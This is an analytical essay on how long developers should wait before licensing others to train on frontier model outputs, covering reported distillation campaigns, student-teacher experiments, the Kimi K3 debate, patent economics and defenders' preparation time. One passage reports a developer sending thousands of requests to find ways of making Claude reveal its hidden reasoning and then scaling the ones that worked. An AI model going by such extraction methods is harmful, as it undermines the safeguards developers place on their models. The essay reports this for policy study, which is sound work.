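Some open-weight developers already train on closed models without permission, so the catch-up lag already reflects that help. Training rights would extend it to companies that obey the bans on such training. If a stronger teacher saves a rival many months, the rights are valuable and granting them early is risky, but the length of the release delay matters much less if the saving is a few weeks.

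### How much unauthorised training has taken place

Most of the public figures come from Anthropic, which counts exchanges, meaning a request to Claude and its answer. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February. Its counts for five of them total about 190 million exchanges.

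| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
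| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |

Alibaba accounts for about four fifths of the September total. The other companies can't be ranked by their totals because the counts cover such different periods. DeepSeek, for example, averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over its two weeks, more than three times Moonshot's daily average. Alibaba's June and September counts overlap, so part of the rise from 29 million to 151 million may come from better detection.

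On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. According to the government-technology news site MeriTalk, the agencies said these six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the agencies consider distillation of American models core to China's AI strategy. CyberScoop's account suggests that they infer this from the scale of the activity.

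The number of exchanges is a weak guide to how much they help a rival, partly because exchanges can serve many purposes. Anthropic found that Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's own customers in ten days, presented the answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training software.

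The amount of data was large enough to matter. In Interconnects, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that the February campaigns had produced 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. At the same rate, the 190 million exchanges in the September count would contain 1.9 trillion to 4.8 trillion. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, used 20 billion tokens of example answers in its post-training. If only one in a hundred of the September exchanges became training data, they would supply about as much.

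But how much a developer gains doesn't depend only on how much data it has. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, noted that DeepSeek had one of China's most powerful models despite having only 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February count. The later figure of 12.1 million weakens that example, although DeepSeek V4 was out by June and so can't have learned from exchanges in July.

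Anthropic says its research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gave no scores. It also says a student can become more capable in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either. If that is right, a licence that excludes those subjects would not fully prevent the student from gaining those skills.

### Experiments with known teachers

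A clean test would train the same model twice, once with the teacher's outputs and once without. Nobody outside the developer can do this for a leading Chinese model, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) by CNAS, a think tank that considers distillation a serious threat. The test would require the developer's base model and private data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Public experiments mostly use much smaller student models.

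DeepSeek trained the best-known student models, several small Qwen2.5 models, on reasoning traces and answers written by DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token, and R1 has many more parameters in total than it has active.

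| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Second student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Third student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within 3 to 9 points of R1. The smallest did fairly well on MATH but got little more than a third of R1's score on AIME, so a very small student lacks much of its teacher's ability.

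Epoch's Anson Ho estimates that without R1's help, reaching such GPQA scores would have taken several times as much pre-training computing power, and reaching the MATH scores at least a hundred times as much. Because the two estimates differ so much, Ho suspects that single tests exaggerate the benefit. Broader comparisons suggest a smaller one. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, and distillation was only one of the methods that made this possible. OpenAI distils its smaller "mini" models from its larger ones, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do much worse on some tests, especially those that need a lot of factual knowledge.

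From this Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power needed several-fold across a broad range of skills. Distillation also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1.

How much a student improves also depends on what the teacher provides. Qwen3's developers reported that a student scored 55.0% on AIME after imitating a teacher's answers, but 74.4% when the teacher graded the student's own attempts. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says answers without the reasoning tokens would be very hard to train on. The developers Anthropic caught evidently agree, since one of them sent Claude over twelve thousand requests, each testing a different way to make it reveal its reasoning, and then used the successful methods on a larger scale. Training rights that covered only finished answers would therefore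 be worth much less than rights that included reasoning traces.

### When a stronger teacher does not help

A smaller, unexpected model is often a better teacher than the strongest one available. According to Lambert, the teams behind Olmo and OpenThoughts, two open projects that publish their training data, have struggled to update their methods to use the strongest models. He also wrote in Interconnects that researchers have seen outputs from some teachers make a student worse, because new data can interact badly with the existing training data.

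A small test by tinuademargaret, *When Better Reasoning Traces Hurt*, shows one way this can happen. A teacher with 72 billion parameters solved 1,700 school mathematics problems in a careful style meant to fix the known weaknesses of a student with 0.5 billion parameters. The teacher restated values and checked its work at the end. The student scored 47.3% after training on these solutions and 49.7% after training on the teacher's ordinary ones. Chance could explain much of a gap that small, but the careful solutions clearly brought no large gain. After reading the student's answers, tinuademargaret thought that keeping up the headings and restatements interfered with its reasoning.

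The benefit also depends on what the student can already do. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, by Apple researchers, found that a teacher's guidance was much closer to ideal on problems the student got wrong than on those it got right, where the guidance tended to be noisy. No single setup worked best for every student and task. Similarly, Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a new field, such as the research-level physics problems in the CritPt benchmark, where American labs are far ahead.

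According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried this with hacking before it released GLM-5.3. Its researchers built security puzzles from public lists of software flaws and collected solutions from another American developer's top model. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade those solutions, and gave up on Fable because its cyber safeguards spoiled the data. GLM-5.3 still lagged by six to seven months on Epoch's cyber index, which was no shorter than GLM-5.2's lag on the British institute's tests. The two sets of tests differ, and GLM-5.3 might have been further behind without the puzzles, but they did not bring it much closer to the frontier.

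### Why estimates of the effect differ

Lambert thinks a stronger teacher has a modest and shrinking effect on leading Chinese models. He says a teacher's outputs matter mostly in supervised fine-tuning, where the student imitates roughly a million good answers. The student then goes through a long stretch of reinforcement learning, in which it has to generate its own attempts. Developers now put much more effort into that later stage, so the imitated answers contribute less to the final result. A frontier model can also grade the attempts, but Lambert considers such grading messy and says nobody can afford to use a model like Fable for it on a large scale.

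CNAS thinks the stages reinforce one another. A student that starts with better examples solves more problems in reinforcement learning, so it has more successes to learn from. Its improved answers can then go into the next model's pre-training. CNAS also thinks capable graders matter more as tasks get harder. Almost any model can check a sum, but few can judge whether someone has correctly converted a large program to another language.

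The disagreement is largely about whether an early advantage lasts through reinforcement learning. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) gives CNAS some support. It found that distilled models reasoned more flexibly than models trained by reinforcement learning alone, more often trying several approaches and keeping track of their own thinking. But the leading developers use both methods, and the comparison does not show how much of the advantage would remain after months of further training.

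CNAS also argues that, in a fiercely competitive market, the companies would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if they put so much effort into something that did not help them. This is good evidence that they benefit, but not that they benefit much. A company will buy even slightly useful data if it is cheap enough, and some of these campaigns paid with stolen cards or used other people's access keys. Lambert adds that buying answers is a way to get computing power without owning chips, which is particularly attractive to Chinese labs that can't get enough of them. An American buyer with access to chips would gain less from this.

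US officials emphasise cost. In April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said distillation campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called such accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Anthropic later named SenseTime as a buyer of Claude transcripts.

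Ho, writing for Epoch AI, takes a middle position. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Ho considers three ways for companies with less computing power to keep up. Inventing better methods probably favours the richer labs, which can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. Copying other labs' methods helps both sides. Distillation is the only one of the three that clearly favours the poorer lab, and Ho guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold but doesn't close it.

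To compare the saving with a release delay, we need to convert it into months. Suppose a developer's effective computing power, counting both new chips and better methods, grows tenfold a year. A threefold saving is then worth log 3 ÷ log 10 = 0.48 years, or nearly six months. If growth is thirtyfold, the same saving is worth about four months. These figures are probably too high, because they assume that distillation cuts all of a developer's computing costs. Ho notes that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

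They also compare a strong teacher with no teacher at all, but a buyer of training rights already has a free teacher in the best open-weight model, which is about four months behind the frontier by Epoch's average. After a three-month release delay, the licensed model would be only about one month ahead of it. Lambert expects strong open-weight models to reduce the need for closed teachers and thinks they may be easier to learn from.

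### The argument over Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a useful test of these views. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) described it as a Mythos-level model that arrived months ahead of schedule. If K3 had reached that level by copying Claude Fable 5, distillation would be an extremely fast way to catch up.

The dates make this very unlikely. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Fable 5 came out, as scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot could hardly have pre-trained a model that large in a few weeks and still had time for post-training. Fable could at most have helped in the last stages, and Lambert thinks it probably had no effect. Consistent with this, Anthropic says the successful campaigns it traced to particular companies targeted the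 older Opus models.

K3 also did not reach Fable's level overall. Using preliminary results, scaling01 calculated that K3 scored 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2, compared with 160 for Fable 5. That puts K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, about five months behind. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. MarketWatch reported in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that Moonshot conceded "a noticeable gap in user experience" with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

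That leaves the Opus models as possible teachers. In February, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had had 3.4 million exchanges with Claude and was after coding, tool use, work as an agent and computer vision. Many of the 23 million exchanges between May and July also came early enough to be useful. K3 is strong in the areas Anthropic listed, as one would expect if distillation had worked. But CNAS warns against reading too much into this kind of pattern, because a developer that put its own effort into commercially useful skills would produce the same one.

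K3 also briefly identified itself as Claude when someone asked about the weather in New York, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Models can pick up this habit from a teacher's answers. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes an experiment with the open model OLMo-3-32B, which had no settled answer when asked who it worked for. After training on GPT-4o's answers, it named OpenAI in 7 of 8 samples, and after training on Claude Sonnet 4's, it named Anthropic in 7 of 8. But Moonshot was secretly sending some customers' requests to Claude, so the person asking about the weather may have been talking to Claude itself. Even if K3 wrote the answer, a student can easily pick up its teacher's name, so we can infer little from it about how much skill the student gained.

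Several observers took a middle position. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called K3 "somewhat distilled" in *On Kimi K3* and judged its post-training closer to the frontier than its pre-training. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-comparison site Arena, told The Information that K3 gave reason to doubt that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

K3 fits Ho's middle position best. Moonshot still had to pre-train the largest open-weight model released up to then, so distillation did not spare it the main expense. K3 came close to the frontier but did not reach it. Lambert is right that Fable contributed little or nothing, but that leaves open how much Opus contributed. Moonshot did use Claude heavily, as officials say, but no public evidence shows that K3 would have been many months later without it. It seems plausible that distillation saved Moonshot one to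 three months, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

### How long a student takes to train and release

The time a student needs depends mainly on whether its developer already has a good base model. Ho assumes about three months for a new training run, not counting the time spent finding out which methods work. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to pre-train a Korean model with 688 billion parameters for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and testing take additional time. In Interconnects, Lambert estimates a lead time of more than six months for a new open model that many people adopt.

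A company buying training rights would know the start date in advance, so it could have its base model ready. Collecting the data might not take long either. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says Alibaba took reasoning traces from Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and used them for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Opus 4.7 came out in mid-April, and Qwen3.7-Max was already available when Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July. If traces from Opus 4.7 did go into Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba collected them and released the model in less than three months.

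A reasonable estimate is therefore three months for an experienced developer that already has a base model, and six months or more for a company that has to build one first. Safety tests or a long argument over what the licence covers would add time in either case.

### How far a student stays below its teacher

A student model can outperform its teacher. Inkling beat Kimi K2.5, one of its teachers, on some tests. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from unreleased versions of Opus. In both cases the developer added a lot of its own training, and the teacher was not a fixed target. A rival that relies mainly on the teacher's outputs will probably fall somewhat short of the teacher.

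A student model trained with full access to its teacher can come close to matching it. The analyst scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, and puts Fable 5 at 160 on Epoch's index and Mythos Preview at 161. OpenAI's models have been gaining about 14 points a year on that index, so one point is less than a month of progress. But both scores are uncertain by several points, and it is a guess that Fable 5 was distilled from Mythos Preview.

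K3 gives a rough range for how far an outside developer's model falls short of its teacher. It scored about as well as closed models from early February, when Opus 4.6 came out. If Opus 4.6 was its main teacher, K3 had no overall shortfall. If the teacher was Opus 4.7, K3 ended up about ten weeks of progress behind, and if it was Opus 4.8, from late May, nearly four months. Anthropic did not say which version Moonshot used most. Two months is a sensible middle value, but K3 learned from much besides Claude, so the true figure for a licensed student could easily be higher or lower.

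This shortfall reduces the value of training rights just as the training time does. If a student takes three months to make and ends up two months below its teacher, open-weight models reach its level two months before they reach the teacher's. The time the licence saves is therefore the catch-up lag minus the release delay, minus five months for the training and the shortfall. With a ten-month lag and a two-month delay, the licence saves three months, but with a four-month lag it saves nothing even if there is no delay.

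Those five months are close to the lag of the Chinese developers that already train on American models as soon as they come out. The two figures are not fully independent, because the two-month shortfall comes from one of these developers' models, but their closeness suggests a licence would not speed the developers up much. American companies that obey the bans have more to gain. So does anyone who wants a narrow skill in which a student model can equal its teacher and other open-weight models are far behind.

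## How long a developer needs to earn back its costs

A developer pays most of the cost of a model, including computing power, experiments and researchers' salaries, before it can sell access. Each answer the finished model produces costs relatively little. If others are licensed to train on the model too soon, their models could take customers while the developer is still recovering its early spending.

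In a June 2026 passage that Willison quotes, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that a frontier model earns back a significant part of its cost in the few months after release. Newer models then overtake it, competitors appear and profit margins shrink. Ball was objecting to government limits on who could use new models, which stop sales. A ban on training only holds off some competitors, so a developer loses less from allowing training early than from releasing a model late. Ball's argument supports a delay of a few months, but he gives no figures for a model's cost or how quickly a developer earns it back.

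Public accounts don't show what any one model cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, but those totals cover experiments, training several models and answering customers' requests.

### How quickly the price of a given ability falls

Prices give some idea of how long the profitable period lasts. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA's science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

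The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, which halves the cost about every two months. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of ability until competition and better technology bring the price down, which fits Ball's account.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year, which halves the price every four to five months. Both estimates may overstate the fall for demanding work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that heavily distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and are more brittle elsewhere, so a cheap model with the same score may not fully replace a more expensive one.

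Profits also don't necessarily fall as fast as prices, because the developer's own costs fall too and lower prices attract more customers. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues for this reason that open-weight models threaten frontier developers less than they seem to. This is a good argument about the company as a whole, but it doesn't apply to an older model. OpenAI's Luna undercut o3, so OpenAI could keep its customers even as they left o3. A student trained on o3 at that point would take little business from o3, though it might compete with Luna.

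Being first seems to remain valuable even after others come close. In September 2026, Mozilla listed an open-weight model that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index and cost 30% as much. Yet according to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies, which develop most of the strongest open-weight models, earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Some of that difference must come from politics and from the many companies that use open-weight models without paying their developers. But the difference is hard to explain unless many customers also pay extra for the best model or for a supplier they already know.

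### Nordhaus's trade-off

The economist William Nordhaus studied a similar problem, how long a patent should last, in *The Optimal Life of a Patent* (1967). He starts by observing that information is expensive to produce but cheap to reproduce. If competitors can copy an invention immediately, the inventor may never recover its cost and so may not develop it. A patent stops competitors from copying the invention for a time, which lets the inventor charge more.

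Longer protection makes more inventions worth the expense. It also keeps prices high for longer on inventions that companies would have developed anyway, so some people who would have bought them at a lower price go without. In Nordhaus's account, protection is the best length when one more year would bring in new inventions worth exactly as much as the public would lose by waiting another year for lower prices on the rest.

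Budish, Roin and Williams (2016), in *Patents and Research Investments*, restate the inventor's side of this in a short formula. A company invests if

p × min(t, T) × π ≥ c

where p is the chance that the research succeeds, t is the length of protection, T is the time until the invention is obsolete, π is the yearly profit under protection and c is the cost. The expression min(t, T) means whichever of the two periods is shorter.

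A hypothetical project costs $200 million, has a 50% chance of success and would earn $40 million a year if it succeeded. The company needs ten years of protection to break even on average, because 0.5 × 10 × $40 million = $200 million. If the invention will be obsolete after six years, the company can expect to earn at most $120 million, and no patent, however long, would be enough to recover the cost. This limit matters a great deal for AI models because they become obsolete quickly.

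The formula assumes that profit stays constant until protection ends, then drops to zero. A model's earnings are more likely to start high and shrink every month, and they would not drop to zero as soon as the first student model appeared.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A model costs $1 billion before release. In its first month it earns $300 million after the cost of serving customers, and each month it earns 20% less than the month before because newer models and unlicensed open-weight models compete with it. If nobody ever trained on it under licence, it would earn $1.5 billion in total ($300 million ÷ 0.2).

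Now suppose training rights start after a delay of D months, and students appear three months later. From then on, the model's earnings halve every month. Adding up the months before and after the students arrive gives, in millions of dollars:

total earnings = 1,500 − 1,125 × 0.8^(D + 3)

The second term is the amount the developer loses to the students.

| Release delay | Lost to licensed students | Total earnings |
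|---|---|---|
| None | $576 million | $924 million |
| 1 month | $461 million | $1,039 million |
| 3 months | $295 million | $1,205 million |
| 5 months | $189 million | $1,311 million |
| 12 months | $40 million | $1,460 million |

With no delay, the developer falls $76 million short of its costs, but a one-month delay is enough to cover them. If the model had cost $1,300 million, the developer would need a five-month delay. If it had cost $1,600 million, the developer would not recover its costs even if others were permanently banned from training on the model. The first month of delay is worth $115 million to the developer, but the thirteenth is worth only $8 million, so a developer in this position would have little commercial reason to insist on a long wait.

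The result depends heavily on how fast earnings fall. Suppose the model earns $150 million in its first month and 10% less each month after that, which again adds up to $1,500 million. The developer now needs about ten months to cover a cost of $1,000 million and about nineteen to cover $1,300 million. Nobody outside the companies knows which rate is more accurate, and the companies have a reason to claim the slower decline.

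To see how the length of the delay affects the public, suppose one company can build its model for $1,000 million and another needs $1,300 million, with earnings as in the table. With a one-month delay, only the first model gets built. A five-month delay gets both built, but people who want cheap models trained on the first must wait four months longer. If society loses $100 million of value for each month of waiting because some customers can't afford the original, the longer delay costs it $400 million. The longer delay is worthwhile only if the second model would bring society more than that after its own costs.

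Both the developer's protection and the public's wait end once open-weight models match the first model without a licence.

### How much a longer delay would encourage

A regulator could account for the difference between the two companies by giving each model its own delay. In *A Word on Optimal Patent Life*, Arditti (1966) proposed that a patent should last just long enough to make the project worth starting. Under that rule, the cheaper model would get a delay of one month and the other would get five. But the regulator would have to rely on each developer for its costs and expected earnings, and a developer could get a longer delay by exaggerating its costs.

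Renewal fees partly solve this problem. West German patent owners had to keep paying to maintain their patents, so they had a reason to drop patents they no longer valued. *Patent Protection* used their renewal decisions from 1953 to 1988 to estimate what patents were worth in four fields, including computers and medicines, and found that inventions became obsolete quickly. Charging a developer a rising monthly fee to keep its ban on training would similarly show how much it still valued the ban.

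The most important unknown in setting a single delay for everyone is how many more models developers would build if it were longer. Economists have struggled to measure this kind of effect even for patents. Budish and colleagues found "essentially no credible empirical evidence" after almost half a century of research. Studies of stronger patent laws in Japan, new medicine patents in 26 countries, and patent reforms in 60 countries over 150 years found no measurable rise in research by domestic companies. This doesn't show that patents are useless, since companies invent for a world market and a change in one small country may hardly affect their plans. From their work on cancer trials, Budish and colleagues calculate that an extra year of protection might increase research by 7% to 24%, but only under an assumption they call very strong.

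Competition between developers may matter more than any of these estimates. Nordhaus assumed a single inventor with no rivals. Scherer (2015), in *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection*, also examines a race in which several companies together spend as much on an invention as it will ever earn. In such a race, a bigger reward mostly pays for duplicated effort. Across 32 sets of assumptions, the best patent length averaged 21.2 years with a single inventor and 0.8 years with a race. Scherer calls both cases unrealistic and expects real industries to fall in between. Several frontier AI developers are spending enormous sums to reach similar abilities within months of one another, so frontier AI looks closer to the race than most industries do, which favours a short delay.

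Companies can also profit from being first without legal protection, because competitors need time to notice an invention and copy it, and customers tend to stay with a brand they know. In a survey of 100 American companies that Scherer cites, patents were necessary for developing only about 14% of inventions. Scherer simulated markets in which imitators arrived after two to four years and then took 10% to 20% of the innovator's share each year. Companies still spent about 90% of the ideal amount on research in the largest market, but in the smallest they spent nothing in six cases out of nine. The market for frontier AI is large, but imitators arrive in months rather than years, so the result is only mildly reassuring for a developer.

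A very short delay could also lead a developer to release its model later. *A Minimum Optimal Patent Term* points out that companies with too little protection wait to invest until the work becomes cheaper or the market grows. Suppose a developer would release a model in January if training rights began six months after release, but would wait for cheaper chips and release it in September if they began after only two. Training rights would start in July under the longer delay and in November under the shorter one, so the longer delay would benefit everyone. This outcome is less likely in a race, where a developer that waits may lose its customers to a competitor.

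### Where the patent analogy fails

An inventor who wants a patent has to publish how the invention works. Competitors can study it immediately, look for a different way to do the same thing, and use the invention itself when the patent expires. Nordhaus mentions that companies without protection may keep their information secret, and patents are partly a bargain to prevent that.

The delay protects the developer of a closed model without requiring it to reveal its secrets. Customers see the model's answers but not its weights, training data or methods, and often not its reasoning traces. Even when the delay ends, buyers of training rights get examples of what the model can do rather than instructions for building it. Society therefore gets less in return for waiting than it does from a patent, which is an argument for a shorter delay or for requiring the developer to provide more when the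 delay ends. For instance, a government could accept an extra month or two if the rights then included reasoning traces.

A ban on training on a model's outputs gives much narrower protection than a patent. A patent owner can stop a competitor who made the same invention independently, but a ban on training doesn't stop anyone from building an equally good model without those outputs, and several companies do so every year. A long ban therefore does less harm than an equally long patent on "language models that can write software" would. It also helps the developer less, because most of its competition comes from companies that either don't train on its outputs or do so without permission.

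These differences make it unwise to take a number of years from patent law, but the trade-off and the limit set by obsolescence still apply.

### Charging for training rights

A developer that is paid for training rights can sell them sooner and still earn back its costs. Sequoia Capital did not suggest a price for these rights. In the worked example, the company with costs of $1,300 million needed a five-month delay to break even without fees. With a two-month delay, it would earn $1,131 million and need the other $169 million in fees. With no delay, it would need $376 million in fees.

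A falling price could also replace a fixed date. The students in the example cost the developer $576 million if training rights begin at release, $295 million after three months and $40 million after a year. A developer could offer the rights from the first day and lower the price each month roughly in line with those losses. Buyers in a hurry would pay for early access, and the others would wait. This would address only the commercial reason for a delay, since a high price doesn't help people prepare for a dangerous skill.

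There is some old evidence that companies would keep doing most of their research under compulsory licensing. Scherer cites a 1973 study in which 25 British companies estimated that they would cut research by an average of only 8% if they had to license all their patents at "reasonable" royalties. The companies were answering a hypothetical question, though, and each licence would have gone to a competitor who still had to make and sell a product.

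An open-weight student can end the market for later licences. The developer in the example could recover its $169 million by selling licences to ten companies for $17 million each, but once the first buyer publishes a good student, the other nine no longer need a licence. The developer would have to collect nearly everything from the first buyer or sell to all ten at the same time. It could charge much less if the buyer kept the student private, because the student would take fewer of the developer's customers and other developers couldn't use it.

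Buyers also won't pay more than their head start over free open-weight models is worth. For general ability, that head start may be close to nothing, because a student model takes time to train and loses some of its teacher's ability. A developer that needed $169 million from such buyers would probably not get it. Fees seem more promising for narrow skills where open-weight models are far behind.

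### Periods that others have chosen

Lawmakers and software companies have already had to decide how long a competitor should wait. The periods they chose range from months to years.

| Arrangement | Wait | When the wait starts | What others can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US data exclusivity for new medicines | 5 years | Approval of the medicine | Rely on the maker's trial data |
| Business Source License | At most 4 years | Publication of each version | Use the code under an open-source licence |
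| Functional Source License | 2 years | Publication of each version | Use the code under an open-source licence |
| xAI's Grok-1 | About 4 months | First release to users | Use the weights under an open-source licence |
| xAI's Grok 2 | About 1 year | First release to users | Use the weights, but not to train other general models |

The rule for medicines is in some ways a closer match than patents. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, makers of generic copies can't use a company's trial results to apply for approval until five years after its medicine is approved, if the medicine has a new active ingredient. The wait is four years if the generic maker challenges one of the company's patents. A competitor may still run its own trials, just as an AI developer may still build a model without the teacher model. The period also starts when the medicine is approved for sale, whereas a patent's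 term runs from the filing date and can be half over by then.

Congress chose the five years as part of a bargain. Makers of generics got cheaper approval because they didn't have to repeat the trials, and the original makers got a guaranteed period without competition from those generics. A new medicine takes years of trials and can sell for well over a decade, so five years is a modest part of its commercial life, but it would be longer than the entire commercial life of an AI model.

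The Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB introduced, lets anyone read and modify a program's code but restricts its use in real products. The seller chooses when the code becomes open source, up to a maximum of four years. Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, created the Functional Source License in 2023 because it considered four years too long for software. Its licence forbids only competing uses and lifts that restriction after two years.

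Both licences treat each version separately. A competitor can take the two-year-old code, but customers can buy the current version from the company that wrote it, so the company's protection comes largely from its continuing improvements. Frontier developers are in the same position. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* argues that a developer can't keep its market with a fixed level of ability and has to keep improving its models or offer better services around them. But AI moves much faster. At a 13-fold fall each year, the price of a given score drops 169-fold during the two years that Sentry chose. A wait that covers the same part of a model's commercial life would last months.

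The nearest example within AI is Elon Musk's xAI. It gave its first users access to Grok-1 in November 2023 and published the weights in March 2024, but only for the pre-trained model, before it was fine-tuned for conversation. When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said the company would publish each model once the next one was mature, which he expected to take a few months for Grok 2. xAI published Grok 2's weights in August 2025, a year after the model's release, when it was already selling Grok 4. Musk said Grok 3's weights would follow in about six months, which would also be about a year after that model's release.

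Musk's rule protects the developer's newest model, but only xAI could decide when a successor was mature, so outsiders could not plan around it. Grok-1 came with a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use. Anyone could download Grok 2 after a year, but its licence forbids using the model or its outputs to train other general-purpose models, except to fine-tune Grok 2 itself.

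## How long defenders need to prepare

Once a developer has recovered the cost of a model, it has little commercial reason to forbid others from training on it, but there may still be a safety reason. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who maintain the software and criminals who want to break in. If the maintainers get the model first, they can repair the flaws before attackers have anything as good.

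The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls this head start an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Toner proposes it as an alternative to keeping dangerous capabilities from the public permanently, which she expects to fail. The first model to reach a given ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but a gaming computer can often do the same only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land.

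The buffer is the time society has to build defences against a new capability before it becomes widely available, and *adaptation time* is the time society needs to build them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation partly because controlling the spread gets harder as more companies learn to build advanced models.

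Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to slow the spread a little, as developers already do when they keep their best models closed. The other is to forecast a dangerous capability earlier, so that preparation can start sooner. A release delay slows the spread, but only until someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model without a licence. For hacking, UK AISI estimated that this happens 4 to 7 months after the closed model's release.

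### Why better tools can help attackers at first

Whether a flaw-finding tool available to everyone favours attackers or defenders depends on how good the tool is. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled conflicts in which attackers and defenders both invest more. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, the extra investment helps the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high.

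In a simplified version of the software case, a program has 100 flaws. Its owner and an attacker search for them separately, each with the same chance p of finding any particular flaw, and the owner repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the owner misses it, which has probability p × (1 − p).

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws the attacker can use |
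|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

When the attacker and the owner both search badly for flaws, the attacker finds few. If both have better tools, the attacker finds many flaws that the owner has missed. If both have excellent tools, the owner misses almost none.

A head start lets the owner skip the worst part of this curve. If the owner has the 90% tool while the attacker is still using the 50% one, the attacker can use 5 flaws instead of 25. Once the attacker gets the 90% tool as well, the number rises to 9.

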